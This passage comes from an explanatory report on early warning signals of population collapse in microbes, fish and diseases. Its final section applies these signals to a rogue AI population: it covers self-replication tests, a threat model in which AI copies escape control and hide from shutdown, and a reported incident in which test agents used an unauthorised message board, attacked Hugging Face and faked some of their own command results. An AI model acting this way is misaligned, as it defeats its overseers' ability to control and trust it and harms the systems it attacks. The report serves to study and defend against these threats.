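The classic results are therefore good evidence about populations that hardly evolve. They do not rule out masking in fish, insects or microbes that adapt while the pressure on them builds over many generations. Support for masking in such populations comes from models and from indirect evidence, such as that from the algae and the cheaters.

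### A direct test of masking

The yeast system would suit a direct test because researchers can locate its tipping point and grow many replicates at once. They can also freeze microbes indefinitely and restart an experiment from them, as *Microbial Experimental Evolution* explains. This lets them stop evolution in some cultures while letting it continue in others.

Suppose researchers start two groups of cultures from the same yeast and raise the dilution factor equally in both. They let one group evolve. Every five days, they replace the cells in the other group with thawed ancestral yeast at the density each culture had just reached. This removes any evolved changes but preserves each culture's deviation from its stable size, which the researchers need to measure recovery. They also freeze and thaw the evolving cells at the same times, so that handling doesn't create a difference between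 the groups. They keep additional cultures of both kinds at a constant dilution factor to show what happens without rising pressure.

Adaptation can matter only if the pressure rises slowly enough. If the dilution factor increased by 1% a day instead of 10%, it would take about 162 days to go from 500 to 2,500, enough time for roughly 1,600 generations if the yeast survived that long.

Evolving cultures are hard to measure in the usual way because they gradually stop being replicates of one another. If one culture evolves a higher stable density than another, the variation between them will rise even if both recover quickly. Researchers would therefore need to freeze a sample from each of several evolving cultures every few weeks, grow many copies of each sample, and measure the warning signals among those copies.

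Two 96-well plates would hold 120 copies of a sample if only the 60 inner wells of each were used, as Sanchez and Gore did. Counting each copy daily for five days would give 480 pairs of consecutive counts. By the formula used earlier for the yeast, that should be enough to distinguish a return rate of 0.5 per day from one of 0.3, because the autocorrelations would differ by about 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.05. With the 46 replicates that Dai, Vorselen and colleagues followed, the standard error would be about 0.08, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

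The researchers could find each evolved sample's tipping point by starting further copies at many densities and dilution factors. They could then compare the signals with the population's actual distance from collapse. If adaptation weakened the signals only because it had moved the tipping point further away, the signals would still be accurate. If evolving yeast gave weaker signals than ancestral yeast at the same distance from its tipping point, the signals could falsely reassure a manager. Running the original cultures to collapse would also show how many generations beforehand the signals appeared in each group.

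The researchers could test the role of genetic variance by starting some populations from a single clone and others from a mixture of strains. According to the models, the mixed populations should adapt faster and show weaker signals at a given date, but the variation between strains might itself add fluctuations.

A shorter test could use populations that have already evolved. For example, the Monash group could expose revived ancestors and their evolved descendants to the same rising stress for a few weeks and measure how quickly each recovers from small disturbances. This would show whether past adaptation changes the warning signals, but it would not show what happens when a population is still adapting and about to run out of useful variation.

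## Do changes in traits and genes give warning when numbers do not?

Traits such as body size and swimming speed often change before numbers do, but the same change can mean that a population is in trouble or that it is coping. Stress affects individuals first. An animal that is short of food may move less, then lose weight, then fail to breed. The count falls only when deaths exceed births, and even then it falls slowly. If a herd stops breeding and a tenth of the adults die each year, 73% of the herd remains after three years, but weighing the animals could have revealed the problem in the first year.

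Traits can also be easier to measure. One day's catch gives a usable average weight, while estimating the variance or autocorrelation of population size takes dozens of counts.

A change in a trait can be hard to interpret. If the fish in a lake are getting smaller, they may be starving, which suggests that numbers will soon fall. They may be growing less because the water is warm, and would grow normally again if it cooled. Or small fish may be surviving better because they slip through the nets, in which case the population is adapting. The average length could be the same in all three cases.

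### Starved predators

Clements and Ozgul tested whether adding body size to the usual indicators improves the warning of population collapse. They kept *Didinium nasutum*, a single-celled predator, in small tubes and every day fed each culture about 300 *Paramecium*, its single-celled prey. From day 18 they cut the ration steadily to nothing over 20, 15 or 10 days, while a fourth group stayed on full rations. Each day they removed a tenth of the liquid, counted the predators in it and measured their width.

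The researchers calculated five indicators from the counts, plus the average and standard deviation of body size. Hungry predators should shrink, and sizes should vary more if some individuals get more food than others. They then tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven indicators. To add up indicators with different units, they expressed each one as its distance from its average so far, in standard deviations. They counted it as a warning when the total rose far enough above its running average.

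The score for each combination was the share of collapsing populations that set off an alarm minus the share of well-fed populations that did. A perfect method would score 1. The best combinations scored about 0.7 under slow decline and 0.6 under fast decline. The most reliable combination overall used the coefficient of variation of the counts together with both measures of body size.

When the alarm was set at one standard deviation, it went off up to 16 days before the population's threshold, but it also gave false alarms in more than half of the well-fed populations. At two standard deviations, only about 10% of those populations gave false alarms. At that setting, including body size produced more correct alarms and fewer false ones, and reliable warnings came up to 10 days (about 20 generations) ahead.

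These scores rest on few populations. The researchers analysed only the starved cultures that they judged to have crossed a threshold: five under slow decline, four under medium and seven under fast. They compared these with ten well-fed cultures. Four alarms in the five slow cultures and one in the ten well-fed ones would give a score of 0.7. With one fewer alarm in the slow group, the score would be 0.5, so the difference between 0.7 and 0.6 means little. The best of 127 combinations would probably also do worse on new populations than on the ones used to choose it.

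At the stricter threshold, 85% of the most reliable combinations included body size, but 76% of all combinations (96 of 127) include at least one of the two size measures. At the looser threshold, about 60% of the most reliable combinations included body size, which is lower than expected from a random choice. The better evidence for body size is that it improved the balance of correct and false alarms at the stricter threshold.

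### Polluted *Paramecium*

Cerini and colleagues looked at the order in which behaviour, body size and numbers change. They divided 30 small dishes of *Paramecium caudatum* equally between three treatments. One group received more copper sulphate every day for ten days, another received five predatory flatworms per dish, and the third was left alone. A camera on a robotic arm filmed every dish every three hours, about eight times per generation, and software measured the speed, length and number of the cells.

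The polluted cells slowed down and then shrank, and then their numbers fluctuated more before declining. The table shows when each difference from the untreated dishes became detectable. The researchers counted a population as collapsed when it fell below 10% of its earlier size.

| Change in the polluted populations | Generations after pollution began |
|---|---|
| Slower swimming | 3.18 |
| Shorter bodies | 3.96 |
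| Higher coefficient of variation in numbers | About 4.2 |
| Fewer cells | 4.83 |
| Collapse | 5.34 |

Behaviour therefore changed about one generation before the number-based signal and 1.65 generations before the decline (rounded to two in the paper). Because a *Paramecium* generation lasts about 23 hours, the extra warning was about a day. A second statistical method also put the changes in speed and length well before the decline, but the likely times of the two changes overlapped too much to tell which came first.

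The flatworms did not produce this sequence. Numbers began to fall at once, and neither speed nor length showed a clear trend. *Paramecium* can slow down and become rounder when they sense these predators, but the researchers suggest that the hunting was too intense and the dishes too small for such defences to develop. The type of pressure may also matter, because copper weakens cells before it kills them, whereas a predator can eat a healthy cell and leave the others unharmed.

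Measuring a single trait can also mislead. The polluted cells' speed fell and then seemed to level off before their numbers declined, so an observer who measured only speed might have concluded that they had adjusted to the copper. Cerini and colleagues argue that a sequence of changes is more reliable, because a drop in speed followed by a drop in size suggests that the cells' ways of coping are failing one after another.

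Their experiment could not test how often that sequence would cause a false alarm, because every polluted population they analysed collapsed. Two populations with flatworms survived, but the team excluded them to avoid confusing changes before collapse with changes due to adaptation. A proper test would need populations that slow down, shrink and then recover under the same pollution.

Behaviour can affect the counts too. The software tended to miss cells that stayed still, and the daily top-up of water set them moving, so the count jumped each day. The team removed this cycle from the data and checked the videos by eye. In the wild, a change in behaviour could alter the chance that an observer counts a given member of the population (the detection probability), making a stable population appear to grow or shrink.

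### When traits move first

Whether a trait or the numbers respond first depends largely on how fast conditions change. Baruah, Clements and colleagues (2018), in *When do shifts in trait dynamics precede population declines?*, modelled a population whose growth depends on how close a trait is to the best value for its environment. Environmental change opens a gap between the average trait and that best value. A gap ten times as large moves the trait ten times as far in one generation but reduces population growth by a hundred times as much. When change is slow, the gap stays small and the trait moves while numbers hardly fall, but after a sudden change, numbers crash before the trait has moved far.

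In the simulations, the trait could change before population size did only when the best trait value took more than about 15 generations to shift by 1.5 units. In those cases, the trait could also change before the standard deviation and autocorrelation of population size. Greater genetic variation increased this lead, but only under slow change. The lead shrank when selection was allowed to use up the variation.

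Plasticity could make the trait an earlier warning than population numbers even under faster change, as long as individuals responded to a cue that tracked the environment. Snow cover is one such cue, which ground squirrels use to time the end of hibernation. A higher reproductive rate also helped, because it delayed the decline in numbers.

Baruah and colleagues then reanalysed the data on starved *Didinium*. Numbers fell before body size did in seven of nine cultures under fast decline. Body size changed first in seven of nine under medium decline and in four of seven under slow decline. These results fit the model's prediction for fast change, but the four of seven under slow decline is little better than an even split. Baruah and colleagues suggest that the predators shrank too little under slow decline for the change to stand out.

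To decide whether the trait or the numbers responded first, the researchers compared their proportional changes, added up over 20 generations in the simulations, and treated the larger total as the earlier response. In the model the average trait starts at 2, so a change of one unit counts as 50%. If it had started at 20, the same change would have counted as 5%, and the numbers might have appeared to change first. Cell width has a true zero, which avoids this problem, but a 10% change in width may still be easier or harder to detect than a 10% change in numbers.

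Traits may still be most useful as warnings where masking is strongest, because in the model the same genetic variation that weakens the signals in a population's numbers also makes its traits change more.

### Earlier maturity in northern cod

Northern cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland supported major fisheries for hundreds of years before collapsing in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992. Olsen, Heino and colleagues (2004), in *Maturation trends indicative of rapid evolution preceded the collapse of northern cod*, found that the fish had been maturing younger and smaller up to the closure. The age at which half the females were mature fell from about six years in the mid-1980s to about five in the mid-1990s.

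Heavy fishing favours fish that breed early. If 80% of cod survive each year, a cod that matures at six instead of five has a fifth less chance of ever breeding. If only 40% survive, the chance falls by three fifths. But earlier maturity can also be plastic, meaning that it happens without genetic change. Fishing leaves more food for the remaining fish, and cod that grow faster usually mature younger.

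To separate these explanations, the researchers used survey data on 10,778 females to estimate how likely an immature fish of a given age and length was to mature within the year. Fish of the same age became likely to mature at smaller and smaller sizes. Faster growth alone would not explain this, because a five-year-old of a given length would have been as likely to mature as before. Growth was also poor during the collapse, and poor growth normally delays maturity. This is strong evidence of evolution, although the researchers could not rule out immigration from other cod populations or a plastic response unrelated to growth.

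They then repeated the analysis using only the data available at earlier dates. In the three areas they studied, the trend was clear with 95% confidence by 1985, 1986 and 1989, three to seven years before the closure. But Olsen and colleagues warn against reading such a trend as a sign of imminent collapse. It showed that fishing was intense enough to change how the cod reproduced, but not how much more fishing the stock would survive.

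After the closure, the trend stopped and may have reversed, even though the stock remained very small. The trait had responded to the fishing pressure, so any return towards normal was weak evidence that numbers were recovering.

Other stocks show how hard such trends are to interpret. The length at which Eastern Baltic cod mature fell from about 40 cm to about 20 cm between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s. Researchers had blamed heavy fishing, but *Centurial Variation in Size at Maturity of Eastern Baltic Cod* shows that the decline continued after fishing had almost ceased, while the fish became thinner. Harvested yellow perch in Lake Erie shifted the other way, towards later maturity, as Gíslason, Heino and colleagues (2019) report in *Reaction norm analysis reveals rapid shifts toward delayed maturation*.

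In *Intense Habitat-Specific Fisheries-Induced Selection at the Molecular Pan I Locus*, Árnason, Hernandez and Kristinsson (2009) used both a gene and a trait to warn of a possible collapse in Iceland's cod fishery. One variant of the gene is common in shallow-water cod and another in deep-water cod. Fishing was heaviest in shallow water, and among fish born in the same year, the frequency of the shallow-water variant fell by an average of 8% a year. The cod were also maturing earlier, as cod had in Newfoundland, so the researchers proposed that the fishery might soon collapse. The stock's survival would not have proved them wrong, because the government had recently cut the annual catch limit by about a third. The rapid loss of one variant is good evidence of strong selection, but it does not by itself show that a collapse is near, because a stock can lose most of its shallow-water fish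 and still have many deep-water ones.

### Tipping points in a population's genes

A population's genetic make-up may also have tipping points. In *Tipping points and early warning signals in the genomic composition of populations*, Aguirre and Manrubia (2015) modelled genomes with eight positions, each with two possible forms, giving 256 possible genomes. A mutation changes one position. Many genomes are lethal, so the viable ones form clusters with few routes between them. The researchers gradually changed how well each genome reproduced, added small random disturbances, and calculated which genomes the population would come to contain.

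Most of the population stayed in one cluster until another became slightly fitter, then shifted abruptly to that one. Near that point, the population took much longer to settle. Two clusters compete roughly as two strains in a flask would. Starting from equal numbers, a strain that multiplies 10% faster per generation outnumbers the other 100 to 1 after about 48 generations. With only a 1% advantage, this takes about 463 generations.

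This is a genetic counterpart of critical slowing down. When the clusters are almost evenly matched, small environmental disturbances favour first one and then the other, so the population's composition flickers between them. To track this, Aguirre and Manrubia measured the population's average distance, in mutations, from a reference genome. As the shift approached, the standard deviation of this distance rose and its skewness changed.

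The signals precede a shift in the population's genetic make-up, but that shift may be harmless. In the model, average reproductive success may not change much during a sudden shift, so a population that is adapting well could give the same warning as one in difficulty. If the environment changes faster than the population can settle, however, its genetic make-up lags behind and the population may die out. The model tracks the share of each genome while holding the total population constant, so it cannot show whether genetic signals would appear before numbers fall.

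Traits can give more reliable warning than genes. Zhang, Thibert-Plante and colleagues (2019), in *Biodiversity loss through speciation collapse*, simulated two young species that interbreed and merge into one, a collapse that can happen without any fall in numbers. The clearest warning was a change in the distribution of a feeding trait from two peaks to one. Genetic differences and population counts were less reliable because their usefulness varied with the type of disturbance.

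### Reading traits alongside numbers

Traits and genes can show adaptation that population counts do not, but the observer has to measure the right ones and know how the pressure is changing. In the earlier example of fish in a warming lake, only the rise in heat tolerance shows that the fish are adapting.

When those fish lose half their genetic variance, their tolerance rises by only 0.14 units over the next five generations instead of 0.25. By then the variance of the counts is about 1.5 times its earlier value, which would be very hard to detect in so short a time, but the slower rise in tolerance would be easier to see. If individual tolerance has a standard deviation of 0.5 units, sampling 400 fish at the start and another 400 at the end would measure the rise with a standard error of about 0.035, which is precise enough to reveal the shortfall with about 12 generations left.

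The warning sign is that heat tolerance rises more slowly while the lake keeps warming. Tolerance would also rise more slowly if the warming eased, just as the trend in cod maturity stopped when the fishery closed, so the observer needs temperature records to tell which is happening.

Gene frequencies can be just as informative when researchers know which gene matters. In Sanchez and Gore's mixed yeast cultures, counting cooperators and cheaters separately would have revealed a weakness that was almost undetectable from the total number of cells.

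The ciliate experiments are weaker evidence on this point. The starved predators were clonal, so their shrinking was mostly plastic, and the polluted *Paramecium* collapsed after about five generations. Both experiments show that traits can reveal distress. The northern cod are better evidence that traits can reveal adaptation before a collapse, but this evidence comes from one stock, with no unfished population for comparison.

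Traits can also hide adaptation. *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* notes that a plastic increase in growth might conceal an evolved decrease. Researchers can check for this by raising the offspring of earlier and later generations under the same conditions, if they have kept living or frozen stock. They would also have to estimate the population's remaining genetic variance, or expose some of its offspring to harsher conditions than it has faced, to find out how much further it can adapt.

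## Can the signals tell recovery from collapse?

Early warning signals alone cannot show whether a population is about to collapse or recover, because they rise as it approaches a threshold from either side. The populations described so far started above the threshold and could sustain themselves. A population below it would die out if left alone, but it can persist if newcomers keep arriving, as when travellers keep bringing a disease into a well-vaccinated country.

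### A population kept going by arrivals

Suppose each member of a population produces b offspring per unit of time, the removal rate is 1, and one newcomer arrives per unit of time. If b is below 1, the population settles around the size at which births and arrivals together balance removals:

mean = 1/(1 − b)

One extra member adds offspring at rate b and disappears at rate 1, so deviations die away at a return rate of m = 1 − b. Every birth, arrival and removal is a random shock that changes the number by one. At the mean size, these shocks come at a combined rate of 2/(1 − b), which takes the place of s² in the earlier formula, s²/(2m). Hence

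variance = 1/(1 − b)²

autocorrelation over one time step = exp(−(1 − b))

As b rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the mean rises from 2 to 10, the variance from 4 to 100 and the autocorrelation from 0.61 to 0.90. Once b passes 1, the population can grow without newcomers, so in this case the rising signals precede a recovery.

In the logistic example, autocorrelation also rose from 0.61 to 0.90, but that population was heading for extinction. Its growth margin fell from 0.5 to 0.1, while the margin here rises from −0.5 to −0.1. In both models the return rate equals the absolute value of the margin, so autocorrelation shows how far the population is from the threshold but not which side it is on.

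| Population | Growth margin | Autocorrelation | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining, pressure rising | 0.5 to 0.1 | Rises | Falls |
| Self-sustaining, pressure easing | 0.1 to 0.5 | Falls | Rises |
| Dependent on arrivals, reproduction rising | −0.5 to −0.1 | Rises | Rises |
| Dependent on arrivals, reproduction falling | −0.1 to −0.5 | Falls | Falls |

A population that crosses the threshold goes through two of these stages, so its autocorrelation rises and then falls. Someone running an elimination campaign who sees this peak can't tell from autocorrelation alone whether the disease has crossed the threshold or turned back just before it. The same ambiguity arises during evolutionary rescue, when a population's numbers fall and then rise again.

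In these two models, the trend in mean population size distinguishes recovery from collapse. Rising autocorrelation signals an approaching recovery if the mean is also rising, and an approaching collapse if the mean is falling. This works only if the observer counts the same share of the population throughout.

### When the share of cases counted changes

O'Dea and Drake (2018), in *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission*, studied the arrivals model with incomplete counts. In one simulation, transmission (b) rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per week while the chance that a doctor reported a case fell from 50% to 10%. The two changes cancelled out, so the expected number of reports stayed at one a week even though the disease was close to a comeback. In another, reports rose fivefold because reporting improved from 10% to 50%, while transmission stayed at 0.9.

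The decay time, 1/m, does not depend on the share of cases reported, and it rises from 2 to 10 weeks in the simulation where the mean stays flat. O'Dea and Drake found a second measure that does not depend on that share either. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies each week's count by that count minus one, averages the results and divides by the square of the mean count. According to their formula, it rises from about 1.43 to 1.87 as b goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

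Estimates from a single series varied about five times as much as the change they were meant to detect. Averaging over 1,000 series made the change clear. A country with case reports from many districts could average across them in a similar way, but one small outbreak area could not.

### Eliminating a disease

Infectious diseases are a useful test because health workers push them towards extinction, and the organisms that cause them can adapt. The threshold is a reproduction number of 1, where each infected person infects one other on average. In the arrivals model, the reproduction number is b.

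It matters a great deal which side of the threshold a disease is on when a campaign ends. Harris, Hay and Drake (2020) note in *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* that malaria cases in Sri Lanka rose from 17 to 440,644 between 1963 and 1968. The World Health Organization abandoned its global eradication programme in 1969 because of drug resistance and a shortage of money, according to *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*.

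In *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence and leading indicators*, O'Regan and Drake (2013) simulated diseases approaching the threshold from both sides. They slowly raised vaccination to eliminate a disease, or lowered it to let one return, and compared the trends in the indicators with those in simulations where vaccination stayed constant. Most indicators distinguished approaching elimination from no change very well. Before a return, the trends overlapped too much with those in the constant-vaccination simulations to be of much use.

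Part of this difference may come from the amount of data. With vaccination changing by 0.2 percentage points a year, the approach to elimination lasted 450 years in one model and 470 in the other, while the approach to the disease's return lasted 30 and 10 years. A disease that depends on arrivals also causes few cases, so chance has a larger effect on the counts.

O'Regan and Drake's theory predicted that, if conditions changed extremely slowly, the coefficient of variation would rise before a disease was eliminated and fall before it returned, which could help tell the two apart. But in one of their models, it was also expected to rise before a return when vaccination changed at a more realistic speed. In the arrivals model, it stays at exactly 1 because the standard deviation and the mean grow together.

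Cases can also stay low for years after a disease crosses the threshold. In one simulation, outbreaks remained small and sporadic for at least ten years. *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* (Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the absence of an outbreak doesn't show that a disease is below the threshold, even if travellers keep bringing it in. It adds that reversing conditions only to where they stood when the outbreak began won't eliminate the disease, because it had crossed the threshold some time before.

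Brett (2020) had more success with an algorithm trained on simulated outbreaks. It predicted the mid-2000s return of mumps in England four years ahead. Whooping cough resurged in the United States after 1980, but the algorithm did not classify the situation reliably until 1992. Such an algorithm can learn patterns specific to a disease's return from its training examples, but its accuracy then depends on how well the simulations match the disease.

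### Drug-resistant malaria in Kericho

In Kericho, adaptation probably caused the warning signals rather than masking them. Harris and colleagues analysed monthly malaria cases from two fairly isolated tea plantations, where the drug chloroquine had kept transmission low. Chloroquine still worked fully in December 1981. Resistance then spread, and in April 1993 cases reached two and a half times the previous monthly peak.

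Nine of the ten indicators rose between those dates. Five produced a statistically significant warning at some point in the last eight years. The month-to-month change in variance gave the earliest warning, about 65 months before the outbreak, but it lost significance a few months later. Evidence from autocorrelation and decay time strengthened sharply 24 months before the outbreak. Variance itself became significant only four months before the outbreak.

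As the parasite adapted, it reproduced more under treatment, which would have moved its growth margin up towards zero, as in the arrivals model. The mean number of cases also rose throughout the period (its Kendall's τ was 1), which fits a resurgence. Harris and colleagues note that the theory suits a slow, steady cause such as spreading resistance. They would not expect such signals before a resurgence caused by imported cases or a sudden failure of control.

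Counting the rising indicators overstates the strength of the evidence. Many of the ten are closely related, and the researchers tested each one every month without correcting for the number of tests. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled the months, which also removes the ordinary similarity between neighbouring months. Real counts drift more than shuffled ones even when no threshold is near, so some of the results may look more significant than they are. The researchers also assumed that the disease crossed its threshold in the month of the outbreak. If cases lagged behind the crossing, some of the warnings may have come after it.

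### One COVID-19 wave after another

The signals did poorly when a new wave of COVID-19 began before the last one had faded. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, calculated ten indicators for 27 European countries in 2020. No more than three rose significantly in any country, and most tended to fall.

The tail of the first wave was a transient, like the early swings in the water flea cultures, and it faded slowly. If people stay infectious for ten days and the reproduction number is 0.5, cases fall by about 5% a day and take about 138 days to drop from 10,000 to 10. In the European countries, the reproduction number typically rose from its lowest value to its second-wave peak in only 42 days. Cases were still falling from the first wave, and the variance fell with them.

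In simulations by Dablander and colleagues, most indicators worked well if the reproduction number stayed at 0.5 for 200 days before it began to rise. If it stayed there for only 25 days, many indicators performed poorly, and the usual test for a rising trend detected almost none of the approaching waves. A fall in the indicators didn't work as a warning either, because they also fell when no second wave followed.

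O'Brien and Clements (2021) were more optimistic. In *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, they analysed cases in 24 countries and found that variance, autocorrelation and skewness together could predict sharp increases in cases, but that reliability varied between waves with the amount of critical slowing down.

### Fish stocks after fishing eases

A collapsed population may have a separate threshold for returning to high numbers, and the signals should also appear before it crosses that threshold. Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard (2019), in *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, looked for such signals in a model of twelve North Sea fish species. They simulated 30 years of heavy fishing, then reduced fishing to zero over 10 to 50 years in 1,500 simulations and kept it heavy in another 300. Cod recovered in every simulation where fishing was reduced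 and in none where it stayed heavy.

The best indicator combined autocorrelation in biomass with the spread of body sizes. When fishing declined most slowly, it gave a warning before more than 86% of the recoveries and a false alarm in 13% of the stocks that did not recover. Requiring a signal in two consecutive years reduced these figures to 83% and 7%.

Body size helps show which way a fish stock is heading, because it tends to fall before a collapse and rise before a recovery. But average size can also rise because fish live longer once fishing eases. In the simulations, fishing eased for all the stocks that recovered and no others, so the test could not show whether the signals predict recovery or merely detect lighter fishing. A harder test would include stocks that stay collapsed after fishing stops, which are the ones managers most need to recognise.

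Clements and colleagues also analysed two real cod stocks. The North Sea stock seemed to be recovering slowly, and 3 of 15 indicators gave signals there in consecutive years from 2011, though they only just passed the threshold for an alarm. All three included body size. The Western Baltic stock, which did not seem to be recovering, gave no signals. These results are consistent with the simulations, but they are not strong support because they come from only two stocks with short records.

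### Adapting to the collapsed state

Adaptation can also delay recovery after the original pressure has gone. *The role of adaptive evolution in ecosystem collapse and recovery* (Chaparro and Carle, 2021) describes a study of this by Chaparro-Pedraza, Matthews and colleagues. When too many nutrients enter a shallow lake, it can lose its rooted plants and turn murky. The plants should return quickly once nutrients are reduced far enough, but their return may take a long time if species have adapted to the murky lake. Chaparro and Carle recommend starting restoration early because this adaptation can go further the longer the lake stays murky.

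Adaptation could cause this by moving the threshold for recovery. Suppose the plants would initially return once nutrients fell below 3 units, and each year in the murky state lowers that threshold by 0.1. Cutting nutrients to 2.5 units after three murky years would restore the lake, because the threshold would be 2.7. The same cut after ten years would fail, because the threshold would be 2.0, and a manager relying on the original threshold would wrongly expect a recovery. If the species later readapted, the signals might rise and the plants might return with no further change in nutrients.

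### Measuring the direction

Comparing the growth rate at low density with the removal rate shows whether a small population can sustain itself. For a disease, health workers can estimate how the two rates compare by tracing where people caught it. In the arrivals model, new cases appear at a rate of 1/(1 − b), and one per unit of time comes from outside, so the imported share is 1 − b. This share falls from 50% to 10% as b rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Missed cases don't bias it as long as doctors are equally likely to report imported and local cases. Dablander and colleagues suggest that estimating the reproduction number directly may take no more resources than the usual signals and be more reliable.

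With an Allee effect, this measurement shows only whether a few survivors could rebuild the population. To judge whether a large population is safe, an observer also needs to know the unstable size.

If the population contains resistant types, the observer should measure their share and growth separately. In an invented example, an old variant of a virus causes 1,000 cases a week and a resistant one causes 50. Under strict control, the old variant's cases fall by 40% a week and the resistant variant's by 10%. After four weeks, total cases have fallen by 85%, but the resistant share has risen from 5% to 20%. If officials then relax control enough to raise each variant's weekly growth factor by 20%, from 0.6 to 0.72 for the old variant and from 0.9 to 1.08 for the resistant one, the old variant will keep declining while the resistant one grows by 8% a week.

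Drake, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Phylogenomic early warning signals for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic waves*, tested whether fast-growing variants could warn of new waves. They searched virus genomes collected in the United Kingdom between August 2020 and March 2022 for groups of related viruses that were growing unusually fast compared with others from the same place and time. For one of the best indicators, the first correct warning came on average 5.4 days before a wave began. The timing ranged from 20 days before the first Delta wave to 7 days after the start of the earliest wave studied. Even the late warnings came before a significant rise in hospital admissions.

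Drake and colleagues chose that indicator from about 1.4 million combinations of settings after seeing how each performed on the same seven waves, so it would probably perform worse on new ones. It also uses growth rates relative to other variants. A variant can gain on its competitors while its own cases fall, as the resistant one did under strict control, so its rising share shows that the virus is adapting but not that a wave is coming. To predict a wave, officials would need to know whether the variant's reproduction number is above 1, or would be once they relaxed control.

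## What could defenders count in a rogue AI population?

A rogue AI population would consist of copies of AI systems that run and copy themselves without any authorised operator. A birth happens when one copy installs and starts another. A removal happens when someone deletes a copy, shuts it down or cuts off its computer. The growth margin is the rate at which each copy starts new ones minus the rate at which defenders and accidents remove them.

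A member of a rogue AI population is harder to define than a member of a fish population. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and a computer that has loaded the weights can run many agents at once. An agent here is a running model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as writing and running programs. Twenty servers might each hold one copy of the weights and run 50 agents, so defenders could count 20 copies or 1,000 agents. If a hosting company closes one server, the population loses one copy and 50 agents. Copies can also sit unused on a disk, like seeds in soil, and produce no activity that defenders could notice. Agents are easier to detect, but the population can recover from losing them all as long as a copy of the weights survives and something can start it.

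No self-sustaining rogue AI population was publicly known as of early October 2026. The evidence comes from tests of separate skills, from estimates, and from incidents that resemble parts of the problem.

### How far the skills have come

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured the skills a model would need to replicate. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, cover obtaining money and computing power, copying out model weights, installing them on new computers and keeping the copies running. The best model in the first round could do many of the component tasks, but models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute later reported that success on its replication tests, run in controlled settings, had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

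A 60% success rate on separate tasks doesn't show whether a population could sustain itself. Suppose replication takes four steps, each copy makes one attempt a day, and each step succeeds 60% of the time. About 13% of attempts succeed, so the replication rate is 0.13 new copies per copy a day. If copies last five days on average before someone removes them, the removal rate is 0.2 a day and the population dies out. If they last ten days, the removal rate is 0.1 and the population grows. The tests provide some evidence about the replication rate but very little about the removal rate, because nobody in a controlled test is hunting for the copies.

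METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, considered both rates in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In its scenario, copies escape their developer's control, earn or steal money, spend it on computing power to run more copies, and then hide from attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to a population that could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people. That conclusion rests on estimates of criminals' earnings and the price of computing power, so it shows that such a population is conceivable, but not that current systems could build one.

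*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a massive cyberattack. Halfway through, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through the world's computer networks. Participants wanted a way to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and they thought the United States had neither the plan nor the tools to do so. They also noted that the government could see little of the agents' behaviour and would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks. The exercise did not test whether the measures participants wanted would work.

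In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer explored three options that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and worldwide: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to counter the rogue system. The first two would destroy or interrupt many of the records that defenders would need to tell whether the population had survived.

### Counting agents in the Hugging Face attack

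In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started the agents on its own computers to test their hacking skills, so they were not a self-copying population. But the incident shows that the same group of agents can look very different from inside and outside.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two of the researchers are from METR and the third is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

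Both numbers depend on OpenAI's internal records. The first source was a copy of the storage area that the agents had used as a message board. It held about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million looked like deliberate messages. Most of these were fragments, because agents had split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After the investigators reassembled the pieces, more than 70,000 messages and files remained, or roughly 60 per agent. The total number of stored entries would have been a poor guide to how many agents had written them.

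The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. At first the investigators had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They traced a random sample of messages back to their writers and found that most of the attack-related ones came from agents outside this set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and could trace only about a quarter. It then supplied a wider set by searching for any agent that had used the board.

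To check the final set, the team traced 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, but could not identify the author of the last one. They concluded that agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. One miss in 100 supports a figure of at least about 95%, so the claim of "well over" 95% also relies on how OpenAI assembled the data.

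This check measures the share of messages, which may differ from the share of agents. If the set had missed 100 agents that each posted once, they would account for only 100 of about 63,000 messages, and a random sample of 100 messages would have about a one in seven chance of including any of theirs. The wide search makes a gap of that size less likely, but the sample could not rule it out.

The figure of 700 is also uncertain because it relies on an AI model that read the transcripts and marked agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, such as by looking for exposed passwords. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand but warn that the AI analysts made errors, and that one initially missed a large amount of data. The share of agents involved also depends on which agents are included in the total. The 700 are about 58% of all the agents that ever used the board, but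 over 90% of the agents active on it at the height of the attack were taking part.

Unlike fish that avoid nets, agents can also tamper with the records. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the result of one of its own commands. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

### What Hugging Face could see

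Hugging Face had none of these transcripts when it discovered the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports more than 17,000 recorded events from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated computing environments). It does not give the number of agents, and the company did not yet know which AI model was involved.

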